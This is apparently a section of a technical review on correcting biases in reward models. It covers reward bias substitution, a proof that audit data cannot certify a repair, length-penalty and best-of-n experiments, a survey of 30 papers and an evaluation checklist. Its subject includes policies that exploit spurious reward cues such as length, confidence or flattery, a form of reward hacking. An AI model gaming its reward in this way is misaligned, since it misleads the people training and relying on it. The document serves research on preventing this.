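Most of the repairs in the previous section are supported mainly by better benchmark scores, and benchmarks test a reward model on responses that already exist. These scores only roughly predict the quality of a policy optimised against the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models on preference labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each one. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its policy's quality, as judged by the other reward models, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

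When a repair stops a policy from raising its score through one spurious cue, training may push it towards another, because such cues tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, a reward model repaired for length bias can pass every test for that bias while the policy trained on it becomes overconfident.

### Audit data and the policy's own responses

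Engineers test a repair on the audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses such as RM-Bench or held-out preference pairs. The policy's own distribution is the set of responses the policy produces after training, or that best-of-n selects. This distribution depends on both the starting policy and the reward model, so repairing the reward model changes it.

A typical repair for length bias uses audit data to estimate g, the number of points the model gives for each extra word, and subtracts g × length from every score. The remaining linear effect of length on those same data is then exactly zero, so the repair will always pass a test for that effect there. But g may be wrong for the policy's responses. For example, a reward model might give more points per word in essays than in short answers, and a policy might produce mostly essays.

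### What can happen after a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing two policies, one trained with the original reward model and one with the repaired version. They check how the true reward changes and whether the average level of any other spurious cue changes.

| True reward | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
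| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A repair counts as having "no effect" if it leaves the policy unchanged. The same is true if it only shortens responses, unless the true reward includes a preference for brevity.

Overcorrection has two causes, which an engineer can tell apart by applying the repair at partial strength, say 25%, 50% and 75%. If any of these partial repairs gives a better policy than no repair, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the cue carried useful information that adjusting the strength won't recover.

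### Why audit data cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on audit data alone can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the engineer knows the true reward of every audit response. They prove this by constructing four situations that look identical on the audit data but have different outcomes.

Let each response have a length, a confidence and a quality. The true reward is quality, the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, and the repair subtracts length from that score. In the audit data the three properties are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The four situations share the audit data, the reward model and the repair, so any statistic computed from the audit data is the same in all four. The situations differ only in how the three properties correlate in the starting policy's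 responses.

Training with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting policy gives a new policy of known form:

π_trained(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

When the properties follow a normal distribution, this raises the average of each property by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The repair takes length out of the reward, so it changes average confidence by −cov(length, confidence)/β and average quality by −cov(length, quality)/β. With β = 1, the results are:

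| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the correlation between length and confidence is +0.5 in the middle two cases, so confidence falls along with length. The definition counts a change in either direction as substitution. This seems too broad, because a fall in a second spurious cue is usually welcome. The proof still holds if the sign is reversed, as in this table, and the result is then a real shift from one cue to another.

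The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the starting policy's responses differ from the audit data. It uses normal distributions only to simplify the calculations. If the audit responses instead come from the starting policy and the engineer knows β, weighting each response by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of what training would produce. That estimate is poor when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely gives, which is where reward models tend to go wrong. The theorem shows that a repair can fail despite a good audit result, but it does not measure how often real repairs fail.

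Adding more audit data of the same kind doesn't help. Shinoda and colleagues reported RewardBench accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response had more of a cue and pairs in which it had less. Separate figures are more informative than a single average and can expose a crude overcorrection, but they still cover only fixed responses.

A matching theorem shows that it is sufficient to measure the average true reward and the average level of every other spurious cue on both policies' responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those averages define the outcomes. In practice, the averages are hard to obtain because engineers need a trustworthy measure of the true reward and a complete list of spurious cues. With an incomplete list, they can rule out substitution only among the cues on it. Averages can also hide a cue that rises on some prompts and falls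 on others.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The repair was a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens of response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value.

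| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (open-ended) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8, the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that it answered in its own words. The chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, so its confidence also became less informative. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty is responsible. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed the drop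 in accuracy and the changes in confidence.

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that confidence replaced length. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points between λ = 0 and λ = 8, with 15 points from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left out useful working, which would make this mainly a case of overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on the confidence expressed in the trained policy's responses. Their explanation that confidence replaced length is still plausible, because a length penalty discourages hedging and they cite evidence that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

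The size of the harm is also uncertain. At λ = 8 the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are close to the margin of error. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Published repairs under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published repairs for length bias, null-space projection and locally weighted regression, on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 general requests, and each reward model scored them before and after each repair. The length-adjusted win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which the repaired model's top-scoring response beat the original model's, so 50% means no change. The correlations are between score and length among responses to the same prompt.

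| Reward model | Correlation, no repair | After projection | After regression | Win rate, projection | Win rate, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

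Regression nearly removed the pooled correlation, as the previous section described, but within prompts it turned a mild preference for length into a preference for brevity in all three Skywork models. On mathematics problems, it instead led the four newer models, which had shown almost no preference about length, to favour longer solutions, and the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

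Even the within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict the quality of the picks. Projection brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, but its picks worsened more than any other model's. Regression overshot furthest in the smallest Skywork model, but its picks improved slightly. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other cues here, so they can't tell whether the failures come from overcorrection or substitution.

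### Thirty papers without the necessary evidence

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on repairing biases in preference learning and found that none had the evidence needed to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of those five failures come from the best-of-n tests above, including one for projection, a method that Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop. Twelve other papers reported better policies but did not track enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the repair's own effect on a policy's quality.

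Only three papers tracked any behaviour in the policy's responses beyond their main results. All three tracked length, one also tracked refusals, and none measured confidence. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* trained policies with five reward models and compared benchmark results and response lengths, but length was the cue the repair targeted.

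The BiasReducer experiments, which are not in the survey, came closer to the standard because they covered quality and sycophancy as well as length.

### A checklist

An engineer who wants to claim that a repair worked should take these steps:

1. List the cues to track before making the repair. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and formatting, hedging and refusals are sensible additions. Cues can be linked in unexpected ways. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour them.
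2. Run best-of-n or a short training run with the original and the repaired reward model, using at least two starting policies from different model families. Compare the average level of every cue on the list, and compute correlations within prompts.
3. Measure correctness separately from the reward, preferably with answers that a program or a person can check. Include open-ended questions, since multiple choice missed the damage in the GRPO experiment.
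4. Record the spread of scores before and after the repair, because a change in scale can alter the policy by itself.
5. If correctness falls, repeat the test with partial repairs.
6. Fit the repair again on a second audit set with different raters, such as people instead of a language model, and check that the outcome is the same.

If a repair targets several cues, the second step should include all of them. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that their interventions for different cues affect one another, but leave this for future work.

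Using a language model to judge correctness brings back the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. They overrated models from their own provider even more. Engineers should therefore check the judge's ratings against known answers for each policy it rates.

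### Agreement before and after the repair

The checklist applies to one reward model at a time. To explain a disagreement, engineers should also measure how often the two models agree before and after the repair, using disagreements that weren't used to find the cue or fit the repair. No published study appears to have run this test, though Fein and colleagues came close by comparing how five models treated length before and after projection.

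Agreement on pairs where the models disagree starts at 0%, so a change to either model can raise it but not lower it. The test therefore needs the same controls as a causal test, namely a random edit of similar size and pairs on which the models already agreed. Suppose the models disagree on 200 of 1,000 held-out pairs. After the repair, they agree on 120 of those 200 but disagree on 100 of the other 800. The repair seems to have resolved 60% of the disagreements, but overall agreement has risen only from 80% to 82%.

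A repair can also raise agreement without improving the models. Suppose model A's score is correctness + 0.6 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and model B's is correctness − 0.2 × length + 0.5 × confidence, with length in hundreds of words. In each pair below, the first response is one point less correct than the second. A positive margin means the model scores the worse response higher.

| First response compared with the second | A before | B before | Both after a clean repair | Both after a repair that also removes 60% of the weight on correctness |
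|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words longer, 1 point more confident | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 200 words shorter, 3 points more confident | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

Both repairs set the weight on length to zero, and both produce complete agreement. On the first pair, the clean repair corrects A. After the other repair, both models are wrong because they have lost information about correctness. On the second pair, both models are wrong even after the clean repair. A had chosen the better response only because its reward for length offset its reward for confidence, and removing the reward for length exposes an error that the two models share.

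Labels for which response is better show whether a repair made the models more accurate or only made them agree more often. On a set of disagreements, exactly one model is right about each pair, so the two models' average accuracy starts at 50%. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 such pairs after the repair. If both are right on 65 and both wrong on 15, average accuracy has risen to 75%. If both are right on 40 and both wrong on 40, it is still 50%, and the repair has increased agreement without improving accuracy. If both are right on 20 and both wrong on 60, it has fallen to 30%. Pairs where the better response depends on a difference in values have no correct label and should be counted separately.

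Research on language-model judges gives an idea of how little agreement can prove. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two different kinds agreed with one another more than with the correct labels. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges answered three sets of questions about what follows from a sentence or best explains it. All 32 contradicted the human answer on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one in each set. Some questions are harder than others,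 which could explain part of this clustering. Two reward models trained on the same preference data and repaired in the same way have at least as much reason to share errors as these judges do.

The held-out disagreements are audit data, so a good result on them is subject to the limits that Lamparth and colleagues proved. The engineer should therefore repeat the comparison on new responses, using both the repaired models' best-of-n picks and samples from policies trained on each model. If the models agree on the old disagreements but disagree on the new responses, they still treat some cue differently in a way the original pairs did not reveal.
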